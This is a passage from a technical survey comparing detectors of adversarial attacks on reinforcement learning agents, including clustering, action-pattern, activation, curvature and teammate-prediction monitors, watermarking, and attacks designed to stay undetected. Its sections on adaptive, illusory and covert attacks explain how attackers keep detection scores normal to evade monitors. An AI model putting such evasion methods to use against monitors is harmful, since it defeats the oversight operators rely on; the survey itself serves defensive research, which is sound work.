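Coverage also varies within an episode. According to Majadas and colleagues, varied starting positions in acrobot give the early steps many centres and leave fewer for the later ones. Distances in clean episodes should therefore grow towards the end, making late attacks look easier to detect than they are. This may have inflated the detection results for the Q-value attack, which occurs mainly near the goal. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of clean episodes as an attack, eight of their fifteen detectors appeared to detect it. They therefore compare attacked and clean scores from the same time step.

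Retraining the agent causes a more basic difficulty, because a new policy changes the mix of states and actions the agent encounters even though the transition model P(s′|s,a) stays the same. The clustering detector measures one distance for the whole transition, so it can't distinguish an unusual situation from an unusual outcome. If a new policy takes a safe but unfamiliar route, every step may raise an alarm, and the defender has to record and cluster transitions again. Mittag and colleagues fitted their detectors separately to each of ten frozen policies per environment, so their results don't show how well a detector works after the policy is updated. When they extended their transition detector with a measure of how unfamiliar the state and action were, AUC did not improve and alarms came almost five steps later.

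### Many readings and camera images

A space becomes harder to cover with cluster centres as its dimensions increase. If acrobot's transitions filled all 14 dimensions evenly, increasing the clusters from 256 to 1,024 would reduce the squared clustering error by only about 18%. The actual error fell by 69%, because a trained agent's transitions stay close to a few familiar paths. Clusters may therefore still be able to cover the transitions of a robot with many readings. In the comparison of fifteen detectors, a general density estimate scored 0.666 on Humanoid, which has 45 readings, and 0.816 on the moon lander, which has eight. The simple distance from the normal average did better on Humanoid (0.959) than on the moon lander (0.753).

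Raw images are less promising. A Breakout state has 28,224 pixel values, and an attack that changes each by 0.003, as in the tests of visual foresight, moves the state a distance of about 0.5. A bright four-pixel ball changing position in one frame moves it by up to 2.8. Ordinary play would therefore hide the attack unless the defender first converts the image into a description in which small adversarial changes stand out.

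### Is the store itself a model?

The clustering detector never estimates P, but Majadas and colleagues describe the clusters as a "coarse representation of the trajectory". Whether the stored transitions count as a model depends on how the defender uses them.

Vanseijen and Sutton (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Planning as Learning from Replay*, write that an agent's stored experience can be treated either as its model or as a way to avoid having one. van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, define a model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state. They point out that for state-action pairs the agent has already tried, a store of transitions may be indistinguishable from an accurate deterministic model. The store has no predictions for untried pairs, whereas a trained network can at least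 estimate the outcome.

Villanueva and colleagues use their stored transitions as a model. After an alarm, they find the stored transitions most similar to the current one in state, action and reward, and replace the false observation with an average of those transitions' next states. Their formula gives more distant transitions more weight, presumably by mistake. The average predicts the next state from past experience, much as visual foresight does with a neural network. The repair restored nearly all the lost reward in mountain car, but almost none in cart-pole when the attacker attacked many times in a row, because small errors in the repaired states accumulated until the detector failed.

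Under the uniform attack in cart-pole, a detector using a mixture of Gaussian distributions classified every transition correctly when the test restored the true state after each alarm. With the real repair, it scored −1.71, on a scale where 0 is the performance of an undefended agent and 1 is normal performance. The detector had fitted the clean transitions so closely that it rejected slightly inaccurate repaired states.

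The clustering detector ignores how often each outcome occurs, although the stored transitions contain this information. In the earlier attack on the walker, the attacker reports −1 when the walker stands at 1, and the walker then steps right. With one centre for every clean transition, 20% of these steps raise an alarm because they land on 3 or 4, which should be impossible. Landings on 2 always pass, although they have become twelve times as common. The detector would also miss the one-sided simulation that fools the value function, in which a walker told to stay at the centre never lands on −1. The defender could estimate P from the same recordings by counting the outcomes for each state and action. CUSUM could then detect the simulation if the counts were large enough for the estimate to be accurate.

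## Can an attack be detected from the policy's own behaviour?

The detectors described so far mostly check how the environment responds to the agent. A defender can also check how the agent responds to its observations, since a false observation does little harm unless it changes the agent's actions. Visual foresight compares the agent's responses to predicted and observed frames, but it needs a dynamics model. Other detectors use only the agent's actions, the internals of its network or the judgement of its teammates.

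### Unusual sequences of actions

A trained agent's actions tend to follow one another in similar patterns across episodes. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use this regularity in a detector called AD³ (action distribution divergence detector). AD³ uses 12 clean episodes to estimate how likely each action is to follow each other action. In operation, it makes the same estimates for the current episode and scores it by the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Another 24 clean episodes set the threshold, usually at or just below their highest score.

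Early in an episode the counts are too small to be reliable, so AD³ ignores the first 60 to 400 steps. It then raises an alarm if the score is above the threshold for most of a time window. With the settings for Pong, the alarm can't come before about step 580.

In the walk, suppose again that the attacker reports −1 whenever the walker stands at 1. The walker steps right, usually lands on 2 and then steps back, so a step left follows this step right 80% of the time. In normal operation, a step left follows a step right only about 16% of the time. AD³ could detect this change without access to positions, rewards or the policy's parameters.

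Tekgul and Marchal designed AD³ alongside new versions of the universal perturbation, an attack that earlier researchers had used against image classifiers and game-playing agents. The attacker calculates one pattern of noise in advance and adds it to every frame, which takes about 0.03 milliseconds. In Pong, one such attack held the agent to −21, the worst possible score, even with visual foresight in place. AD³ detected that attack and four others in every Pong episode, with no false alarms, for agents trained by three algorithms. In Freeway, it missed 20% to 50% of episodes in three of fifteen combinations of agent and attack. It performed poorly for the DQN agent in Breakout, where only 70% of alarms were real for four attacks, and both precision and recall were 0.2 for the fifth. An attacked game of Breakout can end after 112 steps, which leaves little time to count actions.

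These scores are probably optimistic. Tekgul and Marchal tuned the settings for each game and algorithm to get the best detection results, which a defender without examples of attacks can't do. Each result also comes from only ten episodes, so even a detector that catches all ten could have a true miss rate as high as 26% at 95% confidence. In a further test on Pong, the agent with AD³ never lost a game under attack, but games stopped by an alarm counted as not lost, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have done equally well.

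AD³ is best suited to detecting attacks that run throughout an episode. An attack that starts late is harder to detect because its steps must outweigh all the clean ones already counted. Tekgul and Marchal concede that an attacker could also strike less often, though this would do less damage, or use a few well-chosen perturbations to lure the agent into a particular state. A man-in-the-middle attacker with a good simulation doesn't need to limit the attack in these ways, because the agent responds to the simulation with normal-looking actions.

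A detector can also check each action together with its observation, as *PolicyGuard* does for backdoors. The paper proves that the detector's uncertainty about normal pairs of state and action shrinks to zero as the clean data grow. This helps to avoid false alarms, but there is no matching proof that the uncertainty stays high for harmful pairs. Checking pairs also does little to reveal an observation attack if the detector receives the same false observation as the agent, because the action can be correct for that observation. For example, the policy should step right when the reported observation is −1.

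### Signs inside the policy network

A defender with access to the network can monitor its activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an action. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, tried eleven standard outlier detectors on the activations of a simulated driver. Each detector was trained on 500 clean samples, each from a different episode. The attacks forced the car to brake, speed up or keep changing lanes. Eight of the eleven detectors reached an AUC of 1.00 on all three attacks, and the weakest reached 0.90.

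The reported AUCs are for the largest perturbation tested, which had a length of 3.0. If the driver tracks five vehicles with four readings each, scaled from 0 to 1, this perturbation moves a typical reading by about two thirds of its range. Smaller attacks may be harder to detect.

Pintor and colleagues also report that one of the detectors prevented crashes, but they set its threshold to flag 10% of clean samples and stopped the car at the first alarm. Drives last up to 40 steps. If false alarms were independent, a clean drive would end after about ten steps on average, and only 1.5% of 40-step drives would finish. A car that stops this early has little chance to crash, whether or not the detector recognises attacks. The attackers in these tests didn't try to keep the activations normal.

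### Curvature around an observation

To compute a perturbation, an attacker searches near the true observation for one that makes the policy prefer a wrong action. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, look for traces of this search. They start with the cost

J(s) = −ln π(a\*|s),

where a\* is the action the policy prefers at the observation s. The cost is low when the policy is confident. The detector calculates the gradient of J, takes a small step η in the direction of its signs while keeping a\* fixed, and compares the new cost with a straight-line forecast:

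L(s) = J(s+η) − [ J(s) + ∇J(s) · η ].

For a small step, L is about ½ · ηᵀHη, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J, so the score measures the curvature of the cost. For example, if an observation has a single reading, the gradient is 2 and the step is 0.1, the forecast rise in cost is 0.20. If the second derivative is −30, the cost rises by only 0.05 and L is −0.15. If the second derivative is −2, L is −0.01.

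Attacked and clean observations should differ because the attacker optimises the observation. Suppose the attacker minimises the cost of a wrong action plus a penalty for moving away from the true observation. Where this total is at a minimum, it can't curve downwards in any direction, so the cost can curve downwards no more sharply than the penalty curves upwards. The smallest eigenvalue of H is therefore at least −c, where c is the largest curvature of the penalty. Training doesn't impose this limit on clean observations, because it adjusts only the network's weights.

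The proof covers only the attacked side. It doesn't show that clean observations have strongly negative curvature, which Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen establish by experiment. In Atari games, clean scores were mostly negative and attacked ones clearly higher. The detector records the mean and standard deviation of L over a clean run and flags observations too many standard deviations away. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean observations, it caught these shares of attacked ones:

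| Attack | Lowest rate in seven games | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.994 | 1.00 |
| DeepFool | 0.860 | 0.996 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.713 | 0.988 |
| Elastic net | 0.687 | 0.943 |
| Carlini–Wagner, adapted to the detector | 0.381 | 0.849 |

The Carlini–Wagner and elastic net attacks search for very small changes that switch the action, and they were harder to detect than FGSM. In the last row, the attacker knew the detection method and also minimised L. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen considered only versions of this attack that kept at least 90% of its effect on the agent's performance. An attacker who gave up more of that effect could presumably be harder to detect. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also tried a second adaptive attack, which makes the network's outputs resemble those for a clean observation. It reduced the detection rate of an earlier test for image classifiers to about 1%, while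 their own method still caught at least 86%.

Even a detection rate of 0.381 per frame is useful against a sustained attack. Suppose the operator raises an alarm when three frames out of ten are flagged. If the flags were independent, this rule would catch about 80% of such attacks within ten frames and raise a false alarm in about one of every 9,000 sets of ten clean frames. Flags on neighbouring frames are unlikely to be independent, so the real figures would be worse.

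The adapted attack is also slow because it takes up to 30,000 search steps per observation. On a Pong agent, Tekgul and Marchal measured about 1.3 milliseconds for FGSM, which needs one gradient. At that speed, 30,000 steps would take about 39 seconds, but the attacker has only about 16 milliseconds before the next frame. An attacker can avoid this delay by computing a universal perturbation in advance. Such a perturbation is also not a minimum for any particular observation, so the curvature argument may not apply to it.

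Other harmful changes involve no search through the policy. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* found that changes such as altered brightness or rotation could reduce agents' performance more than computed perturbations while looking closer to the original image. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen did not test their detector against these changes or universal perturbations. The detector should miss a replayed genuine frame, because the frame has the same curvature as a clean observation.

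The method takes little compute, with one gradient and two evaluations of the policy per observation. But the defender needs the policy's parameters to calculate the gradient, so someone who has bought an agent whose parameters are hidden can't use the method.

### Teammates as observers

In a team of agents, the others can watch for a member that starts to misbehave. Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a recurrent network for every teammate. From the agent's own observations so far, the network predicts a probability p for each action the teammate might take next. When the teammate acts, the agent computes

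z = ln[ p(a) / max p ],

where a is the action taken and the maximum is over all possible actions. The agent averages z over recent steps, or over the whole episode, and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold.

Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to staying, stepping left and stepping right. These actions score 0, −0.69 and −1.79, and a normal teammate averages about −0.39. If all three actions are equally likely, each scores 0 and the step provides no evidence.

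This method needs the teammates' actions but not their observations or parameters. It also identifies the compromised agent and works the same way whether the attacker falsifies that agent's observations or controls its actions directly. The networks learned from 20,000 clean episodes after the team had finished training.

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in two StarCraft battles, a hunting game called Tag and a foraging game. When an attacker took over one agent's actions to minimise the team's reward, the AUC was at least 0.979 in all four environments. For attacks on one agent's observations, it was 0.873 in the foraging game and at least 0.96 in the other three. These AUCs are for classifying whole episodes, not single steps. In the larger StarCraft battle, where episodes last up to 150 steps, the detector caught attacks in fewer than ten steps on average, with a false positive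 rate close to zero. Detection took relatively longer in Tag because the hunters' first moves are almost random.

Kazari and colleagues then trained attackers who could see the predictions and earned extra reward for keeping z high. In the StarCraft battles and Tag, these attackers had to do less damage to become harder to detect. In the foraging game, one attacker did as much damage as the strongest attack while triggering an alarm only about 20% of the time. They suggest two reasons: teammates who observe different things can't predict one another well, and in tasks that need precise coordination, a small change in one agent's behaviour can ruin the result.

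### Continuous actions

A motor command can take any value, so the network can't list a probability for each action. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have it predict a Gaussian distribution instead, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The score becomes

z = −½ · (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

If the prediction is correct, z has a mean of −d/2 and a variance of d/2, where d is the number of values in an action. Unlike the earlier score, z has a normal average that doesn't depend on how uncertain the prediction is, so the detector can use CUSUM on the standardised scores. It keeps one sum for scores that are too low and another for scores that are too high, since a teammate whose actions always match the prediction exactly is also behaving abnormally.

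Kazari and colleagues support their claim that the Gaussian distribution fits by showing that the measured averages are close to −d/2. But any distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ gives this average, so the check doesn't test the distribution's shape. The variance of d/2 does depend on the shape.

They tested four team tasks with an attacker who controls one agent. The table compares the most damaging attack in each task with the one that was hardest to detect:

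| Task | Reward without attack | Most damaging attack: reward (AUC) | Hardest to detect: reward (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | −12.7 | −107.6 (0.996) | −42.7 (0.674) |
| Tag | 101.8 | 64.9 (0.993) | 90.4 (0.653) |
| World Comm | 37.6 | 26.7 (0.995) | 30.4 (0.677) |
| Pistonball | 228.6 | 83.1 (0.999) | 215.1 (0.581) |

Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can go undetected. The rewards support this in Pistonball but not in World Comm, where an agent acting at random did about two thirds as much damage as the strongest attack. They call that loss negligible, although it is 19% of the team's reward. In Multiwalker, the hardest attack to detect did nearly a third of the maximum damage.

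Detection also depends on a constant that CUSUM subtracts from the evidence at every step. For random actions in Multiwalker, constants of 0, 0.5 and 1 gave AUCs of 0.85, 0.99 and 0.55. The main results use 0.5 for Multiwalker and World Comm, 0.75 for Tag and 0.05 for Pistonball. A defender would have to choose a value before seeing an attack.

An informed attacker can aim for the constant average. In Pistonball, where each action is a single number, a piston that always moves exactly one standard deviation further than predicted scores −½ at every step. This is the normal average, so neither sum ever rises. When actions have more values, the attacker can also choose the most harmful direction. Several observers with different predictions make this harder, and a check on the variance of z would expose the unnaturally steady score. The 2025 paper includes attackers trained to keep z near its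 average. One did about 61% of the maximum damage in Pistonball and was detected with an AUC of 0.876, though better training might produce a stealthier attacker.

### Comparing agents with one another

Predicting teammates' behaviour requires clean episodes to learn from. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) instead compares the members of a team after a run and looks for outliers. Each agent controls the traffic lights at one junction and exchanges information with its neighbours. The detector sorts observations into eight groups and records how each agent moves between combinations of observation group and action. It can also use the probabilities with which each agent's network uses information from its neighbours.

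With 25 junctions, a tenth of them compromised, the combined signals reached an AUC of 0.843 when the attacker inverted the reported queues. Against compromised junctions that coordinated their lights, the behaviour signal alone reached 0.917. With 100 junctions, the combined detector reached 0.982 against coordinated attacks and against lights stuck in one phase. Murimi concludes that neither signal is best against every attack, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't be sure which version to use. A tenth of 25 junctions is only two or three, so each AUC from the smaller network rests on few comparisons. The approach also assumes that most agents are honest, because if the attacker controls most of the team, the honest agents become the outliers.

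### Is model-based detection infeasible for teams?

In their 2023 paper, Kazari and colleagues call model-based detection infeasible for teams of learning agents. Earlier detectors from control engineering assume a known model of the system and of every controller, but these agents act in an unknown environment and their policies are neural networks. The 2025 paper makes the more cautious claim that such a model is typically unavailable.

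This argument rules out a known model but not a learned one. Kazari and colleagues collected 20,000 clean episodes to train their networks, twice as many as Danesh and Fern used to learn the dynamics of each environment. Neural policies don't make prediction impossible either, since Kazari and colleagues' own detector predicts what those policies will do.

There are better reasons to expect difficulty. With ten agents and ten actions each, every state has ten billion possible combinations of actions, so counting transitions is impractical and a network would have to generalise from very few of those combinations. Each agent also sees only part of the state. And a detector that finds a mismatch in the dynamics still can't tell which agent caused it.

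In one test in the 2025 paper, each agent checked only whether its own observations looked unusual. Across five attacks in Multiwalker and Tag, the AUC was between 0.50 and 0.61. But this method compares single observations with clean ones and doesn't predict the next observation from the last. Neither paper tries a learned dynamics model against the same attacks, so the claim that one wouldn't work is still untested.

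## Which attacks can no detector see?

All these detectors compare a signal, such as a sequence of states, a prediction error or a teammate's actions, with its normal behaviour. If an attack leaves the signal's distribution unchanged, the detector can do no better than chance. An attack that leaves the distribution of everything the defender can observe unchanged is therefore undetectable, with or without a transition model.

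### Measuring stealth by KL divergence

A limit on the size of a perturbation does not measure stealth, because even a large false reading may be undetectable. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, mirroring a starting position changes the sign of every reading. The two positions are equally likely, so the false one looks as normal as the true one.

Franzmeyer and colleagues instead compare the distribution of everything the agent observes and does under attack with the normal one. If the KL divergence between the two is zero but the agent's true rewards differ, they call the attack a perfect illusory attack. If the divergence over a whole episode is K, the earlier inequality between total variation distance and KL divergence limits every possible detector:

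true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ √(K/2).

With K = 0.02, a detector with a false positive rate of 3% can catch at most 13% of attacked episodes. With K = 0, it flags attacked and clean episodes equally often.

The divergence adds up over time, so Russo and Proutiere use the divergence per step. This is the information rate I, which also sets the bound on CUSUM's delay. They call an attack stealthy if I stays below a chosen limit. An attack with I = 0.00002 reaches K = 0.02 after 1,000 steps.

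In the earlier warehouse test, CUSUM took about three times as long to detect the attack limited by information rate as the one limited by size. The first attack chose its substitute orders at random. A comparable attack that followed a fixed rule could only have an information rate of zero or about 0.56. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, a rate of 0.56 gives a detection delay of about 16 steps, while the random attack's limit of 0.21 gives at least 44. Russo and Proutiere also prove for linear systems that the best Gaussian random attack balances damage and stealth better than any deterministic one. A defender who tests a detector only against deterministic attacks will therefore overrate it.

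Defenders can use the same definition to compare policies. For any level of damage, a linear programme finds the lowest information rate at which an attack could cause it. The higher this rate is, the easier the policy is to monitor. The calculation requires the transition model, and it minimises an upper bound on I instead of I itself. The true minimum may be lower, so alarms may come later than the defender expects.

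### A one-step example

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate a perfect attack with a one-step problem. A rare state occurs with probability 1/3 and a common one with probability 2/3, and each has its own correct action. The paper's expected returns correspond to a reward of 2 for the correct action in the rare state, ½ for the correct action in the common state, and 0 for a wrong action. Without an attack, the agent earns an average reward of 1.

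An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the agent then receives the report "rare" in two thirds of rounds instead of one third. The KL divergence is about 0.23 per round, so if the problem repeats, the simple formula gives a detection delay of about 40 rounds for CUSUM.

A perfect attack produces these combinations instead:

| True state | Reported as rare | Reported as common |
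|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0 | 1/3 |
| Common | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The columns add up to 1/3 and 2/3, exactly as they do without an attack. The agent chooses correctly only when the common state is reported truthfully, so it earns 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/6. This is a loss of five sixths of its return. No test of the reports can reveal this, however many rounds the defender records.

In this problem, 1/6 is also the lowest return an undetectable attack can cause. To push the return lower, the attacker has to report the rare state too often. For example, reporting it in 43% of rounds would cut the return to about 0.12, and CUSUM would need roughly 430 rounds to detect the attack.

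### Why an exact model does not help

When a problem has several steps, the false observations must also respond to the agent's actions as the real environment would to go undetected. Franzmeyer and colleagues divide detection into three tests: whether each observation is a possible state, whether the transitions follow P, and whether the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action. The third test can expose a looped recording, in which every transition is genuine but the second pass repeats the first. If the observations pass all three tests, the observed process is statistically identical to the normal one, even though the true states and rewards may be completely different.

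A known transition model makes the test of transitions exact, but the test can't detect an attack if the observed process matches the model. Suppose an attacker reports the positions of a simulated walker that responds to the agent's commands with exactly the right probabilities. Unlike the man-in-the-middle attacker, this one doesn't alter the commands, so the real walker receives them too. The agent keeps steering the simulated walker back to the centre, but its commands are unrelated to the real walker's position. The real walker therefore drifts at random and reaches one of the ends after about 20 steps on average.

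CUSUM detects no attack here even with all 33 rows of the correct table. The Q-function and the stored transitions don't reveal one either, because they rely on the same false reports, and the agent's actions are normal responses to what it observes.

The attacker needs some randomness in the environment. If the walker always started at the centre and landed where it aimed, the agent's orders would determine every position, and any false report would contradict the model. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that some environments allow no perfect attack. In a grid world from an early version of their paper, the attacker could lure the agent into lava from one starting cell. From another cell, doing so would have violated the transition model, so the attacker did nothing.

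Action attacks are harder to hide completely if the agent still receives the true states. If the substituted actions leave all transition probabilities unchanged, they can't reduce any reward that depends only on the states and the agent's chosen actions. An attack that lowers such a reward must therefore leave some evidence. In the walk, away from the ends, every substituted action has at least a 5% chance of moving the agent to a state its chosen action could not reach. However, an attack can raise a cost that depends on the action actually carried out, such as fuel, without any change in the states.

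### Illusory attacks in four simulated tasks

Perfect attacks are not always possible, so Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attackers to trade damage off against consistency with the environment's dynamics. They tested these attackers on Pendulum, CartPole, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In the 2024 version of the paper, the detector combines Haider and colleagues' ensemble with CUSUM, at a false positive rate of 3%. It almost always detected conventional attacks but rarely detected illusory ones.

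An earlier version used one small prediction network instead of the ensemble, again tuned to 3% false positives. For the smaller perturbation budget, it gives these rewards and detection rates:

| Task | Conventional attack: reward | Detected | Illusory attack: reward | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −797 | 96% | −639 | 2% |
| CartPole | 9 | 94% | 9 | 5% |
| HalfCheetah | −1,571 | 95% | −149 | 4% |
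| Hopper | 144 | 97% | 408 | 3% |

Without an attack, the agents earned −189 in Pendulum, 500 in CartPole and 2,595 in HalfCheetah. Stealth therefore did not reduce the damage from the attack in CartPole. In HalfCheetah, it kept the attacker from driving the reward far below zero, but the agent still lost all the reward it would normally have earned.

These detection rates don't show that the illusory attacks were undetectable, because the detector checked only transitions, which the attackers had learned to keep consistent. A defender could also compare starting observations across many episodes or look for dependence on earlier steps, but such tests need a lot of data. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that the error of standard density estimates shrinks only in proportion to N^(−4/(4+d)) for N samples with d readings each. Halving the error takes four times as much data for CartPole, which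 has four readings, and about 38 times as much for HalfCheetah, which has 17.

One score combines damage and stealth by counting the damage as zero whenever the detector flags an episode. Illusory attacks score highest on it, and conventional attacks score close to zero. Counting the damage as zero is only accurate if the alarm comes before any harm. An attacked CartPole agent kept the pole up for only about nine steps, so even a correct alarm might come too late.

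Hardening did not solve the problem. Franzmeyer and colleagues report that, at the small budget, randomised smoothing improved performance by 61% and adversarial training with ATLA improved it by 10%. At the large budget, the improvements were 15% and 8%. They give the small budget as 0.02 in one place and 0.05 in another. The 61% is also hard to reconcile with their results. Smoothing reduced the normalised damage from the conventional learned attack by 35 percentage points, from 85% to 50%. The only 61-point difference is for a simpler attack, where smoothing increased the damage from 3% to 64%.

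Against illusory attacks at the small budget, smoothing reduced the average damage only from 55% to 47%, and agents trained with ATLA suffered 76%. ATLA trains agents against an attacker that ignores consistency over time, so it may not prepare them for attacks that preserve that consistency. But a variant trained against illusory attackers still suffered 70% damage.

Ten graduate-level students who did not know the study's purpose also tried to spot the attacks in short videos, in a task lasting about 15 minutes. They found illusory attacks harder to recognise than conventional ones, which can make the cart appear to jump sideways. The study was small and used no videos of attacks under the small budget, which should make conventional attacks harder to see. It is therefore weak evidence of how well a trained operator would detect either kind.

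### Hiding among false alarms

An attacker who can't make the KL divergence zero can still make it very small. CUSUM's detection delay normally grows only with the logarithm of T, the average number of steps between false alarms, but this result assumes that the attack stays the same as T grows. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) study an attacker who knows T and chooses a weaker attack when T is larger. If the divergence per step shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the delay grows in proportion to T, so a defender who makes false alarms ten times rarer also makes detection take about ten times longer.

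For a reading with Gaussian noise whose mean shifts by μ standard deviations, the divergence is D = μ²/2. The threshold b and the average delay are then approximately

e^b − b − 1 = T · D and delay = (e^(−b) + b − 1) / D.

With T = 10,000 and damage per step proportional to the shift, these formulas give:

| Shift in standard deviations | Average delay | Total damage before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
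| 1 | 15 steps | 15 |
| 0.10 | 610 steps | 61 |
| 0.033 | 2,330 steps | 77 |
| 0.012 | 5,120 steps | 61 |

For the smallest shift, the usual formula ln(T)/D would give a detection delay of about 128,000 steps. The average delay cannot be that long, because the detector raises an alarm every 10,000 steps on average even without an attack.

The total damage peaks at about 77, five times the damage from a shift of one standard deviation. Ramtin and colleagues prove that if the damage per step is proportional to D^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, the maximum total damage grows in proportion to T^(1−ρ). In this example ρ is ½, so a defender who accepts four times as many false alarms halves the maximum damage. Keeping T secret would help much less, because by the same formulas an attacker who misjudges T by a factor of nine still does more than three quarters of the maximum damage.

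The results cover independent observations and an attack that doesn't change once it has begun, so they don't apply directly to an MDP. They also assume CUSUM is given the attacked distribution, which makes them optimistic for the defender.

If the operator inspects the system thoroughly after every alarm, even a false alarm can end a covert attack. Regular inspections would do the same, and would also expose a perfect illusory attack, if the inspector looks at the real system rather than the agent's observations.

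### What restores detection

The defender can also give the detector information that the attacker doesn't control, which Franzmeyer and colleagues call reality feedback. In CartPole, they protected either the cart readings or the pole readings, and agents trained under attack learned to use the protected ones. The pole readings helped more. In an example from an early version of the paper, an attacker moves the landmarks in the agent's view but not the walls, so the agent could notice that the distances between landmarks and walls are wrong.

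A protected sensor can help reveal an attack even if it is quite inaccurate. Suppose the agent in the one-step example has a second, protected sensor that identifies the true state correctly only 70% of the time. Under the perfect attack, the reports still have their normal frequencies, but they match this sensor less often than they should. The KL divergence rises from zero to about 0.17 per round, and CUSUM would need about 54 rounds to detect the attack by the simple formula.

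Genuine rewards would reveal even more. The agent in that example normally never earns 0, but under the perfect attack it earns 0 in two thirds of rounds. However, Russo and Proutiere, like Franzmeyer and colleagues, assume that the agent calculates its reward from what it observes or does. A reward calculated from false observations is as misleading as the observations, and one calculated from true states and the agent's chosen actions contains no new evidence. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that even rewards from an independent source may be too rare or late to help.

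The third remedy is to add a watermark, a secret random signal, to the agent's commands. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) proves that an attacker who controls a sensor but doesn't know this signal can stay undetected only if the mean-square distortion of the sensor's readings is essentially zero.

The earlier variance test uses this signal inefficiently. As *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) notes, the remainder left after subtracting the predicted reading is normally uncorrelated with the watermark. Under replay, the remainder contains the current watermark with a minus sign, so the two become correlated. In the earlier plant, with noise variance 1 and watermark variance 0.06, this correlation stands out by three standard errors after about 150 steps, whereas the increase in variance takes about 1,250.

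*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) extends watermarking to camera images, for which nobody can write down a transition model. One network compresses each image into a few numbers, and another predicts how these will change in response to the watermarked commands. A version of CUSUM for several readings adds up the prediction errors. If its alarm persists, a backup controller stops the robot without using the camera. The test case is a simulated robot arm that must reach a target without hitting a moving human arm.

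Their analysis shows that a replay increases the spread of the prediction errors but leaves their average at zero. The detector adds the errors as vectors, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Testing the errors' spread, or their correlation with the watermark, would probably detect the replay sooner.

Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the watermark and that the robot's own position and velocity readings are genuine. But if those readings can be trusted, a defender could detect a replay without any watermark whenever the image shows the robot somewhere other than where its joint readings place it. The watermark also moves only the robot, so it can't detect an attacker who leaves the robot's part of the picture genuine and falsifies only the human arm.

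More generally, a watermark protects only observations that respond to the agent's commands. It can't help in the one-step example, because the report arrives before the agent acts. It also fails against attackers who see the final commands, as the illusory attackers do. Watermarking also reduces control performance. To limit the loss, *DynaMark* (2025) trains a reinforcement learning agent to adjust the watermark's strength according to the current measurement and the detector's confidence that an attack is under way. Parameshwaran and colleagues use the same idea and add a penalty for bringing the robot too close to the person.

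## How do model-free and model-based detectors compare in assumptions, cost and performance?

The table compares the main families of detectors for attacks that leave evidence. "Delay" is the time from the start of an attack to the alarm, and the last column shows whether researchers tested each family against adaptive attackers.

| Family | Must know or have | Clean data | Policy access | Attacks covered | Guarantee | Delay | Adaptive attackers |
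|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with a known model | Transition model; the attack's effect or a search for it | None | None | Any that change transition probabilities | Shortest possible delay when false alarms are rare | About ln(T)/I | Yes, attacks that lower I |
| Learned dynamics | Readings and actions | 30 to 10,000 episodes | None, except in visual foresight | Observation and action attacks, faults | On false alarms only, with conformal calibration | About 12 steps | Yes, mostly missed |
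| Value function | Q-function, a limit on its error, rewards | The agent's training data | Q-function | Man-in-the-middle attacks | Eventual detection if the attacker's model is poor enough | Hundreds of visits to a state-action pair | Only attackers who learn the dynamics well |
| Stored transitions | Readings, actions, rewards | About 25,000 transitions | None | Observation attacks | None | Not reported | No |
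| Time-series features | Readings | 30 episodes | None | Sensor and actuator faults | None | 39 to 46 steps | No |
| Action patterns | Actions | 36 episodes | None | Sustained observation attacks | None | At least 580 steps in Pong | No |
| Curvature | Policy parameters | One run | Full | Perturbations computed from the policy | Covers attacked observations only | One frame | Yes, 38% to 85% caught |
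| Uncertainty about actions | Readings and actions | 20,000 episodes | None | Backdoors | On false alarms only, with unlimited data | Scores every step | One strategy |
| Teammates' predictions | Teammates' actions | 20,000 episodes | None | Attacks on one team member | None | Under 10 steps in StarCraft | Yes, some stayed hidden |

Whether a detector is model-based or model-free accounts for little of the variation in this table. Only CUSUM needs the transition model in advance. Methods that learn the dynamics and methods that store transitions both need recordings of normal operation, and the stored-transition method, which is model-free, also needs the rewards. Two model-free families use 20,000 clean episodes, whereas Mittag and colleagues fitted their dynamics networks to 30 episodes.

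*Plan2Cleanse* compares nine backdoor defences and lists itself as one of only two that need neither the policy's parameters nor clean data. But its search for triggers needs a simulator, which is a transition model that the defender can run. The simulator can be somewhat inaccurate because the search looks only a few steps ahead. In a contest between simulated humanoids, the defence raised the backdoored agent's win rate from 35% to 53%.

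### Does a model-based detector need prior knowledge?

RL-CD learns its models from experience, so it does not need the prior knowledge of the dynamics that Majadas and colleagues say earlier change detectors require. When presenting their own method, they make the weaker claim that it avoids approximating the transitions and rewards. This does distinguish it from RL-CD, but it concerns only the effort of fitting a model.

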